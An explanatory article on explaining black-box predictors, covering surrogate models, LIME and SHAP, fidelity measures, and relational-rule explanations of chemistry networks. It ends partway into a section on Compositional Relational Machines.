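# Explaining black-box predictors by breaking predictions into simpler components

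## What it means to explain a prediction by its parts

A predictor is a program that takes facts about a case and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will default or which word comes next. Most modern predictors learn from past examples, and the result is often a mass of numbers that nobody can read. Research on explainable AI tries to make their predictions understandable. One family of methods builds a second, simpler account of the predictions and breaks it into smaller and smaller parts, until each part is something the reader already understands.

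### Black boxes and surrogates

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, use "black box" for a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but unreadable. They also assume that the observer can give it inputs and collect its outputs. A bank's credit model is therefore a black box if the bank keeps it secret, or if it is a large neural network whose weights are all published. Most commercial language models have secret internals. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces of the most widely deployed ones reveal, at best, the probabilities of some output words.

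A post hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the model unchanged. The usual method is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model trained on the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. To build one, we collect some inputs, run the black box on each, and train a small decision tree or linear formula to give the same predictions. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes an early example, TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs.

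A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction and inputs similar to it. Local explanations are usually easier to get, because a decision boundary that is very complex overall may be fairly simple near a single input.

A surrogate describes the model it approximates, not the world. Páez writes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that the target of a scientific model is a phenomenon, while the target of a surrogate is another model. This matters because people often want to understand the phenomenon itself. According to Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, scientists care about models only as a means of learning about the phenomenon.

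A correct explanation of a classifier's prediction may not be a correct account of the thing it classifies. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow therefore explains the classifier's predictions, but not how wolves differ from huskies. Such an explanation still helps people judge the classifier. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before they saw explanations of its predictions and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

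### One loan refusal, explained twice

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a risk model from about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines. The model uses 23 facts from an applicant's credit record to predict whether the borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. For one applicant, "Demo 1", the predicted risk is 95.2%, so a lender would presumably refuse the application.

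A flat explanation of that refusal is a list of the inputs that mattered most:

- the delinquency code for the last 12 months is 6 or less
- the share of accounts never delinquent is 95% or less
- the average age of the credit accounts is 48 months or less
- the average age of the credit accounts is 69 months or less

The last two items look odd, since anything under 48 is also under 69. Nothing in the list clears this up.

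A structured explanation has levels, with each part defined by simpler parts. Here the top level is the full model's prediction, 95.2%. Below it are ten "subscales", each a small model that predicts default from one to four related inputs. The full model multiplies each subscale's probability by a weight to get points, adds up the points and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. For Demo 1, the largest contributions are Delinquency, with 1.973 points, and Trade Open Time, with 1.947.

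Trade Open Time combines three inputs about the length of the credit history, each with its own table of thresholds. An applicant gets points for every threshold they fall below, so someone under 48 months gets the points for both the 48-month and 69-month thresholds. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. On another input, an external risk estimate, an applicant with a value of 33 falls below all four thresholds and scores 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768, minus a constant of 1.094, for a total of 1.799.

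Flat lists also fail to show how the reasons combine. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit report that lists a customer's low credit usage as a strength and having fewer than five open accounts as a possible sign of risk. Both remarks may be accurate, but the customer still doesn't know whether to open more accounts.

The usual definitions of interpretability do not require an explanation to have several levels. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that these definitions implicitly assume the terms in an explanation need no explanation themselves. A structured explanation drops that assumption, but it still has to stop somewhere, and where it can reasonably stop depends on the reader. An explanation for a loan officer can stop at "delinquency code", but one for the applicant probably should not.

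The loan example is easy because the levels are part of the model itself. With a real black box, the levels have to come from a surrogate, and the black box may not compute anything resembling them.

### LIME and SHAP

Two flat methods dominate practice, and much of the work on structured explanations builds on them or reacts to them.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model around one input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and asks the black box to predict each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and allowing only a handful of non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

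L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the input x, L is the mismatch between g and f near x, and Ω is the complexity of g. If the black box bends sharply even near x, no linear formula will fit it well. The mismatch on the altered copies gives some warning of this.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. These changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all orders. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%, and an applicant with no job who wants a large loan has a predicted risk of 80%. Revealing the job status first raises the prediction to 50%, and revealing the loan size then raises it to 80%. In the other order, the loan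 size raises it to 40%, and the job status then raises it to 80%. The job status is credited with 30 points, the average of 20 and 40, and the loan size with 20 points, the average of 30 and 10. The credits add up to the 50-point difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average.

Separately, the two facts add 20 and 10 points, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points come from the combination of being jobless and asking for a lot. SHAP splits them evenly between the two inputs, so the sum doesn't show that the combination had any effect.

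Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per input. They also proved that only SHAP's way of dividing up the prediction meets three conditions: the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when its effect grows. This still leaves a choice open, because the proof assumes some way of "removing" an input. One can replace its value with values from other applicants at random, or only with values that plausibly go with what is already known. The two methods agree only when the inputs are independent of each other.

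Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every method of this type relies on assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading the numbers causally, because a large contribution from "no job" does not show that finding work would make the applicant more likely to repay.

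### Measuring the match

Predictive fidelity is how closely the explanation's predictions match the black box's. For class labels it is the share of cases on which the two agree. For numbers a common measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(gᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the black box's output on case i, gᵢ is the surrogate's, and f̄ is the black box's average output. A surrogate that copies the black box perfectly scores 1, one that always returns f̄ scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. Accuracy uses the same sums, with the true answers in place of the black box's outputs.

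The table gives predicted risks of default for five invented applicants. A risk above 0.5 counts as a prediction of default.

| Applicant | What happened | Black box | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defaulted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | repaid | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | defaulted | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | repaid | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 | repaid | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Surrogate A gives the same label as the black box for everyone except applicant 5, so its fidelity is 80%. Its squared differences from the black box add up to 0.06, and the black box's squared deviations from its own average of 0.6 add up to 0.34. R² is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.34, or 0.82. Yet A is right about only one of the five applicants. Surrogate B is right about all five, but it matches the black box on only two, and its R² against the black box is −2.06. B is therefore an excellent lending rule but useless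 for explaining this black box.

The black box here gets only two of five answers right, and for labels, such a result is possible only when the black box is poor. A surrogate's accuracy can differ from the black box's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If a surrogate has 95% fidelity to a black box that is 90% accurate, the surrogate must be at least 85% accurate.

A surrogate can match a model closely and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear formula fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh interprets this to mean that the surrogate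 missed the behaviour that made the network worth using.

Eshbaugh found the reverse with house prices after training a network on Californian homes in the middle 80% of incomes. The network's linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but it predicted prices much worse than the network did in the middle range and better in the top tenth.

Fidelity scores also need care for other reasons. If a lender approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has 95% fidelity and explains nothing. This is a reason to compute fidelity separately for each class, as some work reviewed in *Unifying VXAI* (2025) does. A local surrogate's score applies only to a neighbourhood of the input, which someone has to choose. In some papers, lower scores are better. *ExplainReduce* (2025), for example, defines fidelity as an average error.

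Two models that make the same predictions may also make them for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by treating language models as stand-ins for one another. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how each answer shifted. Across pairs of models, the median R² was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. The same problem seems to apply to readable surrogates, though the study didn't test them, because fitting a surrogate to a model's outputs doesn't directly train it to produce them the same way. Checking the reasons themselves (explanatory fidelity) requires cases where somebody already knows the correct ones.

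### Built in or added afterwards

In the loan model of Chen and colleagues, the breakdown a reader sees is the computation that produced the score, so it is perfectly faithful and needs no surrogate. This did not reduce accuracy on the loan data, where the model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% to 73.1% for neural networks given the same prepared inputs. Rudin, one of the loan model's designers, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models like this for consequential decisions and that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice.

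That argument is strong for credit records, where the inputs already mean something to people. Images are harder, since nobody reasons in pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had one neural network turn the input into a few concepts and another assign each concept a relevance score. The prediction is the sum of each concept's strength times its relevance:

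f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The relevance scores θ can change from input to input. Training penalises the model when it stops behaving like a linear formula near an input, so similar inputs should get similar explanations. On handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

The sum is exact and readable, but it explains only the last step of the prediction. Neural networks compute both the concepts and the relevance scores, and a person has to infer what each concept means from the images that activate it most. "Self-explaining" therefore covers a range of models, from the loan model, which a person can read all the way down to its thresholds, to a network in which only the last step is simple.

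When a model already exists and its users cannot replace it, they can only add an explanation afterwards. Any explanation, whether built in or added, can be judged by how well it reproduces the model and whether a person can follow its structure. A complete copy of a neural network reproduces the model perfectly, but nobody can follow it. The explanation "refused because of credit history" is easy to follow but reproduces almost nothing of the model. In LIME's formula, L measures the mismatch with the model and Ω measures the explanation's complexity, and lowering one often raises the other.

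## Chemistry networks explained by rules with invented concepts

Grouping the conditions in an explanation and naming each group can make it easier to follow. Its predictions stay the same, so it matches the model as well as before. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2019; first posted in 2018) applies this idea to neural networks that predict the effects of molecules. The networks are tiny by current standards and their accuracy is now mostly of historical interest, but a reader can still check every step of the method by hand.

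### Michalski's trains

The explanations are logical rules produced by inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that learns rules from examples. An ILP system also needs background knowledge, which defines the terms its rules may use.

The usual teaching example is a puzzle by Ryszard Michalski, a pioneer of the field. It shows ten trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and the task is to find a rule that tells them apart. The cars differ in length, shape, roof, wheels and load. One rule that works is that a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car:

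eastbound(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y), closed(y)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". The letter x stands for a train and y for one of its cars.

Ten trains are not enough to settle the rule. Donald Michie (1994), an AI researcher who had printed the puzzle in the computer press, recalled in an open letter that readers had sent in several other rules. One reader proposed that a train is eastbound if it carries more than two kinds of load. Another proposed that a train is westbound if the total number of sides of its loads divides 60. Michie then added ten new trains, labelled according to a secret rule, and all these rules failed, including the one about short, closed cars. The failures are not surprising, since Michie picked the secret rule, but they show how many different rules can fit a handful of examples, which also matters for the molecules.

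### Molecules as yes-or-no features

A deep relational machine is a neural network whose inputs are relational features, which are true-or-false properties of an object stated through relations among its parts. For a molecule, one such feature might be "has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring". The network receives each molecule as a long row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each feature.

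Huma Lodhi introduced these networks in 2013 and, according to *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020), applied them to protein folding and to predicting whether small molecules cause mutations. Lodhi used an ILP system to select the features, whereas Srinivasan, Vig and Bain drew them at random. In their 2018 preprint, the program picks a training molecule, writes out what the background knowledge implies about it (up to a fixed depth), and takes a random part of that description as a new feature, unless it duplicates an earlier one. After up to 10,000 draws for each problem, the networks had between about 200 and 7,100 inputs, followed by three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units each.

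People can understand each input to such a network, but not how its hidden layers combine thousands of them. The explanation method uses only the inputs and the predictions, so it would work for any black box with inputs of this kind.

Turning a rule into features can lose information, as it does in the paper's example. The example splits the rule about short, closed cars into two features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car". A train with a short open car and a long closed car has both features but no car that is both short and closed. To keep that link, a single feature has to mention both properties of the same car. An explanation built from features can therefore express only the links already in those features, whether a person chose them or they were drawn at random.

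### Finding a rule for one prediction

Suppose the network predicts that a molecule causes cancer. The software lists the features that are true of the molecule, called its active features. The explanation is a rule whose conditions all come from this list, so it is certain to cover the molecule.

Next, the software collects the molecule's neighbours. These are training molecules whose rows of ones and zeros differ from its own in at most five places, or at most ten in a wider version of the experiment. LIME would instead make altered copies of the input, but randomly changing a molecule's features may produce a description of a molecule that cannot exist. The network then classifies each neighbour, and the rule should reproduce these classifications.

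The software then searches through subsets of the active features. Each subset gives one rule, which predicts "causes cancer" if all the features in the subset are true. The software scores each rule by its fidelity to the network, which is the fraction of neighbours on which the two agree. Suppose the network predicts that six of ten neighbours cause cancer. A rule that covers five of those six and one of the other four agrees with the network on 5 + 3 = 8 neighbours, so its fidelity is 0.8. Srinivasan and colleagues sometimes call this "explanatory fidelity", but it is a form of predictive fidelity.

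One molecule in the study had 397 active features, which gives 2³⁹⁷ subsets (a 120-digit number), too many to try them all. The software instead used a beam search, which builds rules step by step and keeps only the five most promising at each step, so it could miss the best rule.

### Folding the rule into a structure

Imagine that the search returns this rule for a train:

eastbound ← has a short car, has a closed car, has a three-wheeled car, has a car with a triangular load

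This is a flat explanation with four conditions. *Folding* replaces some of the conditions with a single new term and records the term's definition. *Unfolding* replaces the term with its definition. Srinivasan and colleagues call the new term an invented feature, meaning one that is absent from the background knowledge but defined using only features found there.

Folding the rule above can give this structure:

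- eastbound ← P, Q
- P ← has a short car, has a closed car
- Q ← has a three-wheeled car, has a car with a triangular load

It can also give this one:

- eastbound ← R, S
- R ← has a closed car, has a three-wheeled car
- S ← has a short car, has a car with a triangular load

Four conditions can be split into two groups in seven ways, all of which unfold to the same flat rule. In general, n conditions can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways.

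Regrouping does not change fidelity, because fidelity depends only on the answers a rule gives. P and Q are both true exactly when all four conditions are true, and the same holds for R and S. The flat rule and its structures therefore give the same answer for every possible train, including every neighbour. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for any structure their procedure builds.

But careless folding can break a program. *Transformations of Logic Programs with Goals as Arguments* gives an example that starts from two statements, "p if q" and "q is true". It then defines two new terms, M and N, each as "true if q". Because the definitions match, we can fold N into the definition of M, and M into the definition of N, so that M is true if N is and N is true if M is. If we have also folded M into the statement about p, a computer trying to prove p will loop forever. Srinivasan and colleagues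 avoid this by giving each invented feature a single definition made only of existing features. Their conditions also share no variables, because each is a complete statement about the whole train, so folding cannot break a link between two properties of the same car. Any such link was already kept or lost when the program made the features.

The proof also means that fidelity cannot help anyone choose between the pair P and Q and the pair R and S. Nothing in the network needs to correspond to P, and P doesn't have a meaningful name, so the reader has to work out what P means, if anything. Srinivasan et al. (2022) later took a different approach, using networks that compose their own features from simpler ones.

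### Using an expert's ranking to choose

To choose among equally faithful explanations, Srinivasan and colleagues used a relevance ranking of the terms in the background knowledge by Ross King, a specialist in applying ILP to chemistry. For predicting cancer, King put atoms and bonds at level 1, functional groups and rings at level 2, known warning signs of carcinogenicity at level 3, and the outcomes of genetic tests at level 4. Srinivasan, King and Bain had already used such rankings in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information* (2003) to decide which definitions to give an ILP system first, which produced models of comparable accuracy in much less time.

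King thought a hypothesis was more probable if it used relevant terms, and also if its terms were related to each other. King complained that many machine-made hypotheses seem to "mix apples and oranges together".

The ranking gives each feature a range, from the lowest to the highest level among the terms in its definition. A flat rule has one range across all its conditions, while a structure has a separate range for each group. One range is at least as high as another if its bottom and top are both at least as high as the other's. One explanation is at least as relevant as a second if, for every range in the second, the first has a range at least as high.

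For the trains, suppose that length and being closed are at level 2, and wheels and load are at level 1. The flat rule then has the range 1–2. In the structure with P and Q, P has the range 2–2 and Q has 1–1. Since 2–2 is higher than 1–2, this structure is more relevant than the flat rule. R and S each mix the two levels, so both have the range 1–2 and their structure is no more relevant than the flat rule. Grouping can never lower relevance under this definition, because some group must contain the highest-ranked condition, and that group's range has the same top as the flat rule's and a bottom at least as high.

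The software first searches for the highest fidelity and uses the expert's relevance ranking only to break ties, so the expert's preferences never reduce fidelity.

The definition is quite lenient, because one good group is enough and the leftovers don't count against a structure. We can see this in a real explanation from the cancer data. The network had 2,196 inputs, of which 397 were active for this molecule, and correctly predicted that it belonged to the positive class. The flat rule agreed with the network on the molecule and all its neighbours. It had five conditions:

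| Condition | Content | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| A | a hydrogen atom of a certain type with a charge of at least 0.115 | 1–1 |
| B | a carbon atom of a certain type with a charge of at least −0.111 | 1–1 |
| C | a certain six-membered ring, and a positive Ames test | 2–4 |
| D | a negative salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | 4–4 |
| E | a negative result on one chromosome test, and positive results on another and on the mouse lymphoma test | 4–4 |

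Of the 15 ways to split these into two groups, three tie for the highest relevance. One separates D from the rest, one separates E, and one separates D and E together. The example in the main text by Srinivasan and colleagues puts E in one group and the other four conditions in the second. A person might prefer to separate the atoms (A and B) from the conditions that involve test results (C, D and E), but that split ranks lower because its best range is 2–4 instead of 4–4. The ranking seems to reflect King's point about relevant terms better than his point about apples and oranges.

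Some of the content is also puzzling, because the rule requires a positive Ames test and a negative salmonella test, although the Ames test uses salmonella bacteria. Presumably the two results come from separate records, but regrouping the conditions doesn't explain that. King could nevertheless tell the molecule's class correctly from the explanation. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one expert and one molecule, and Srinivasan and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether invented concepts help readers.

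We can also choose a structure by its size instead of an expert's ranking. *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (2020) also adds new terms that leave a program's results unchanged, but it aims to make the program as small as possible, counting every condition and conclusion. *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation* (2024) presents MaxRefactor, a system guaranteed to find the best compression. By this measure, our train rule should stay flat, since it has 5 parts and the structure with P and Q has 9. New terms save space only when several rules can share them, so the criterion suits large programs better than explanations of single predictions.

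### Results on seven datasets

Srinivasan and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets well known to ILP researchers. Three cover mutagenesis, cancer and toxicity (DssTox), with molecules of many shapes and sizes. The other four come from comparisons of Alzheimer's drugs that share a template and differ in what chemists have attached to it. The table gives averages for narrow neighbourhoods (up to 5 differing features), then wide ones (up to 10), with the numbers of neighbours and conditions rounded up.

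| Dataset | Neighbours | Fidelity | Conditions per rule | Structured explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1 / 2 | 0% / 4% |
| Cancer | 3 / 27 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1 / 3 | 2% / 36% |
| DssTox | 19 / 83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 3 / 4 | 0% / 0% |
| Alzheimer's: Amine | 9 / 23 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 2 / 2 | 0% / 0% |
| Alzheimer's: Choline | 14 / 53 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 2 / 3 | 0% / 0% |
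| Alzheimer's: Scop | 8 / 26 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 2 / 2 | 0% / 0% |
| Alzheimer's: Toxic | 12 / 42 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 2 / 3 | 0% / 0% |

Fidelity ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 in narrow neighbourhoods. It was lower in wide neighbourhoods on every dataset, and it dropped most on the cancer data. The cancer network was correct only 68% of the time, but short rules reproduced its local predictions almost perfectly.

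The highest scores are also the least informative. On the cancer data, a narrow neighbourhood held only about three molecules, each differing from the molecule being explained in at most five features. If that molecule has 397 active features and three neighbours, at least 382 of those features are true of all four molecules. If the network also puts all four in the same class, any one of the shared features makes a one-condition rule with perfect fidelity. Like the readers' theories about the ten trains, these rules all fit, so their fidelity gives no reason to believe one over another.

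A neighbour that the network puts in a different class is more informative. To exclude it, the rule has to include one of the few features that the molecule has and the neighbour lacks. Sometimes the neighbour has all the molecule's features plus others. No rule that covers the molecule can then exclude the neighbour, because rules in this study cannot require a feature to be absent, as in "has no such ring".

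Srinivasan and colleagues deny that the high scores come from neighbourhoods with only one class. They note that a difference of five features can be a large chemical difference, and report that the average mix of classes was fairly balanced on most datasets. This is reasonable evidence, but the average can look balanced even if many individual neighbourhoods are not. On DssTox, even the average was uneven, with about 0.13 positive neighbours for every negative one in the wide neighbourhoods. Always answering "negative" would have matched roughly 88% of those neighbours, slightly more than the rules' 85%.

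The experiment also used the same neighbours to choose each rule and to score it. The molecules being explained were new to the network, but the fidelity figures measure how well the best rule found could fit its neighbours, not how well it would match the network's predictions for other nearby molecules. A stricter test would choose the rule using some of the neighbours and score it on the rest, which is easy with 83 neighbours but close to meaningless with three. Fidelity would probably drop somewhat in the wide neighbourhoods too, but I expect it would drop less than in the narrow ones.

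Structured explanations rarely appeared outside the wide neighbourhoods of the cancer data, mainly because the rules were too short. A rule needs at least three conditions to benefit from structure, since a single condition leaves nothing to group and splitting two conditions into two groups only renames them. DssTox had rules that long, but King had put all its terms at the same level, so no grouping could raise relevance and the software left the rules flat.

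The expert ranking affected far more explanations than the grouping did. In the narrow neighbourhoods, the ranking changed the choice for 82% of explanations on the mutagenesis data and 77% on the cancer data, where King had used four or five levels. The figure was 24% to 38% on the Alzheimer's data, with two levels, and zero on DssTox. At most 2% of the explanations in those neighbourhoods were structured, so nearly all of the ranking's effect came from choosing one flat rule over another rather than from the invented concepts.

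## How a Compositional Relational Machine builds and unpacks an explanation

In the 2018 chemistry experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues found a flat rule and then grouped its conditions into invented concepts, so the concepts had no role in the network's predictions. *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) puts the concepts inside a network called a Compositional Relational Machine (CRM). Every node has a relational feature, and every node after the input layer gets its feature by combining the features of the nodes that feed it. A reader unpacks a concept by following the connections backwards.

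A CRM can learn from the true answers, like an ordinary classifier, or from a black box's predictions, which makes it a surrogate. The machinery is the same either way, so it is easier to begin with the true answers and two small trains in the style of Michalski's puzzle:

- Train 1 has a short closed car and a long open car, and is eastbound.
- Train 2 has a short open car and a long closed car, and is westbound.

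As in the earlier example, "has a short car" and "has a closed car" are true of both trains, so they cannot distinguish the trains when used as separate inputs.

### Simple features

In a CRM, each feature is a rule about a train x. "Has a short car" looks like this:

p(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y)

Here p(x) means that x has the feature. Whoever sets up the system also declares what each relation needs and what it can introduce. For example, has_car needs a train and introduces a car, while short needs a car and introduces nothing.

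With these declarations we can draw the rule's dependency graph, which has one dot for p(x), which supplies the train, and one for each relation on the right. An arrow goes from one dot to another whenever the first supplies something the second needs. For "has a short car", the graph is a chain from p to has_car to short. A feature is *simple* if its graph has exactly one end point, meaning a dot that no arrow leaves. "Has a short car" is simple because its only end point is the relation short.

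"Has a short closed car" is not simple:

p(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y), closed(y)

The car y goes to both short and closed, and neither of them supplies anything further, so there are two end points. (The README file for the CRM code, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *crm*, a catalogue entry for scientific software, lists this rule among the first-layer features anyway. The definition in the paper excludes it.)

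A simple feature can still be fairly long. "Has a car with a triangular load" needs three relations, but they form a single chain. "Has a car that is longer than another of its cars" mentions two cars, and both feed into "longer than", the only end point. Keeping that comparison whole makes sense because a car is longer or shorter only relative to another car.

Simplicity also depends on the background knowledge, so the people who write the definitions decide where explanations stop. If they had already defined a relation short_closed, "has a short closed car" would have one end point, and no explanation would break it down further.

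### Joining rules and equating variables

The CRM builds complex features from simple ones with two operations. The first joins two rules. It keeps the same x in both, gives the other variables separate names, and lists all the conditions together. Joining "has a short car" with "has a closed car" gives:

p(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y), has_car(x, z), closed(z)

In words, the train has a short car and a closed car. The rule does not specify whether y and z are the same car, so it is true of both trains.

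The second operation takes one rule and requires two of its variables to name the same thing. The two must be of the same kind, so we can equate two cars but not a car and a load. Here it adds one condition:

p(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y), has_car(x, z), closed(z), y = z

This is a wordier version of "has a short closed car", and it is true of Train 1 only.

The joined feature is true of both trains, but after the second operation the answer is yes for one train and no for the other. No formula that uses only the earlier yes-or-no answers could produce that difference, so the machine has to check the new rule against the description of the train. A CRM composes the rules themselves and then checks whether each one is true, which is how it keeps links that a network with fixed inputs loses. The check doesn't depend on anything the network learns, so a computer can do it once for each train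 and store the result.

Both operations only add conditions, so a combined feature is true of a train only if the features it came from are also true of it.

### What the two operations can reach

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that these two operations are enough to derive every feature in the chosen language from simple features. The idea is easiest to see by taking a rule apart. Consider "has a short closed car with a triangular load":

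p(x) ← has_car(x, y), short(y), closed(y), has_load(y, z), triangular(z)

The end points are short, closed and triangular. For each one, we keep only the end point and everything that leads to it. This gives three simple features: "has a short car", "has a closed car" and "has a car with a triangular load".

To rebuild the original rule, two joins combine the three features into one rule, which mentions three cars that may or may not be the same. Equating the first car with the second, and the second with the third, makes them the same car. The result lists has_car three times where the original listed it once, but it is true of exactly the same trains. Any rule with k end points can be built this way from k simple features, using k − 1 joins and as many equations as it takes to restore the links.

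The result assumes that the language is fixed in advance, including what each relation needs and introduces, because otherwise the dependency graph isn't well defined. The language must also contain a relation meaning "is the same thing as", which Srinivasan and colleagues add for this purpose. Finally, the result assumes that each feature is a list of conditions that must all hold, so a feature can't express "has no closed car" unless the background knowledge already contains a relation for it.

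I think the more important limitation is that the proof shows only that a route exists. It doesn't explain how to find the useful features among the enormous number that the operations can build, or which route is the right one. For the triangular load, we could build "has a short closed car" and then add the load, or start from "has a closed car with a triangular load" and then add the shortness. Five simple features can be joined two at a time in 105 ways, before we decide when to equate the variables. The concepts a reader sees depend on the route, as with the groupings in the 2018 explanations.

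A derivation can always proceed by adding one simple feature at a time and equating variables as needed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this a linear derivation.

### Nodes with a gate

Each node in a CRM has a logical part and an arithmetic part. The logical part, fᵢ(x), is 1 if the feature of node i is true of train x and 0 if it is false. The arithmetic part works as in any neural network: the node multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function g. The node's output is the product of the two parts. If nodes j and k feed node i, its output is

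hᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) · gᵢ(wⱼᵢhⱼ(x) + wₖᵢhₖ(x))

The logical part sets the output to 0 if the feature is false, however large the weighted sum. No node needs more than two inputs, because joining takes two rules and equating takes one.

The table shows a small CRM with weights invented for this example. Its activation function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. An input node outputs 1 if its feature is true. The last two rows give the scores for the two classes, which are plain weighted sums without a gate.

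| Node | Feature | Inputs and weights | Train 1 | Train 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has a short car | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | has a closed car | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | has a long car | none | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | has a short car and a closed car | node 1 × 0.6, node 2 × 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | has a short closed car | node 4 × 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | has a short car, a closed car and a long car | node 3 × 0.4, node 4 × 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
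| East | score for eastbound | node 5 × 1, node 6 × 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| West | score for westbound | node 6 × 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Nodes 1 to 3 output 1 for both trains. Node 4 joins the first two features. The joined feature is true of both trains, so node 4's gate is open and it outputs 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for each. Node 6 joins node 4's feature with "has a long car" and outputs 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.

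The trains' values first differ at node 5. Its weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 = 3 for both trains, but its gate lets that value through only if the train has a short closed car. Train 1 has one and Train 2 doesn't, so node 5 outputs 3 for Train 1 and 0 for Train 2. Without this gate, the two trains' columns would be identical, and no choice of weights could separate the trains.

The usual way to convert two scores to probabilities is to raise e to the power of each and divide by the total. For Train 1, the probability of eastbound is

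e^3.5 / (e^3.5 + e^1.5) ≈ 0.88

For Train 2 the same calculation gives a probability of 0.73 for westbound. Both predictions are correct.

The numbers inside the nodes reflect the weights, not degrees of truth. For example, "has a short car and a closed car" is true of Train 1, and the value of 1.5 at node 4 comes from the weights. With negative weights, a node could output 0 even when its feature is true.

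The weighted sums let the network handle alternatives, which the rules cannot express. If trains were eastbound when they had either a short closed car or a triangular load, each feature could have its own node, and both nodes could add to the score for East. The weights would then encode the "or", and an explanation of a single prediction would usually show only one of the alternatives.

### Random construction and training

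I chose the six nodes above so that they would include the right feature. Srinivasan and colleagues instead use a randomised procedure. It starts with a set of simple features as the input layer. For each later layer, up to a set depth, it picks existing features at random, applies one of the two operations to them, and adds a node for the result. Dash (2024), in *"Logically" Explainable Deep Networks and an application in drug discovery*, traces the way a CRM computes to Alan Turing's "unorganised machines" of 1948, networks with largely random connections that training could adapt to a task.

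Random construction can easily miss a feature that matters. With 100 simple features, there are 4,950 pairs to join. If the procedure joins 500 different pairs at random, a particular pair has about a 10% chance of being among them, and the procedure would still have to equate the right variables afterwards. If a CRM lacks the feature "has a short closed car", its explanations can't include that feature, however long it trains, and have to use whatever related features it has.

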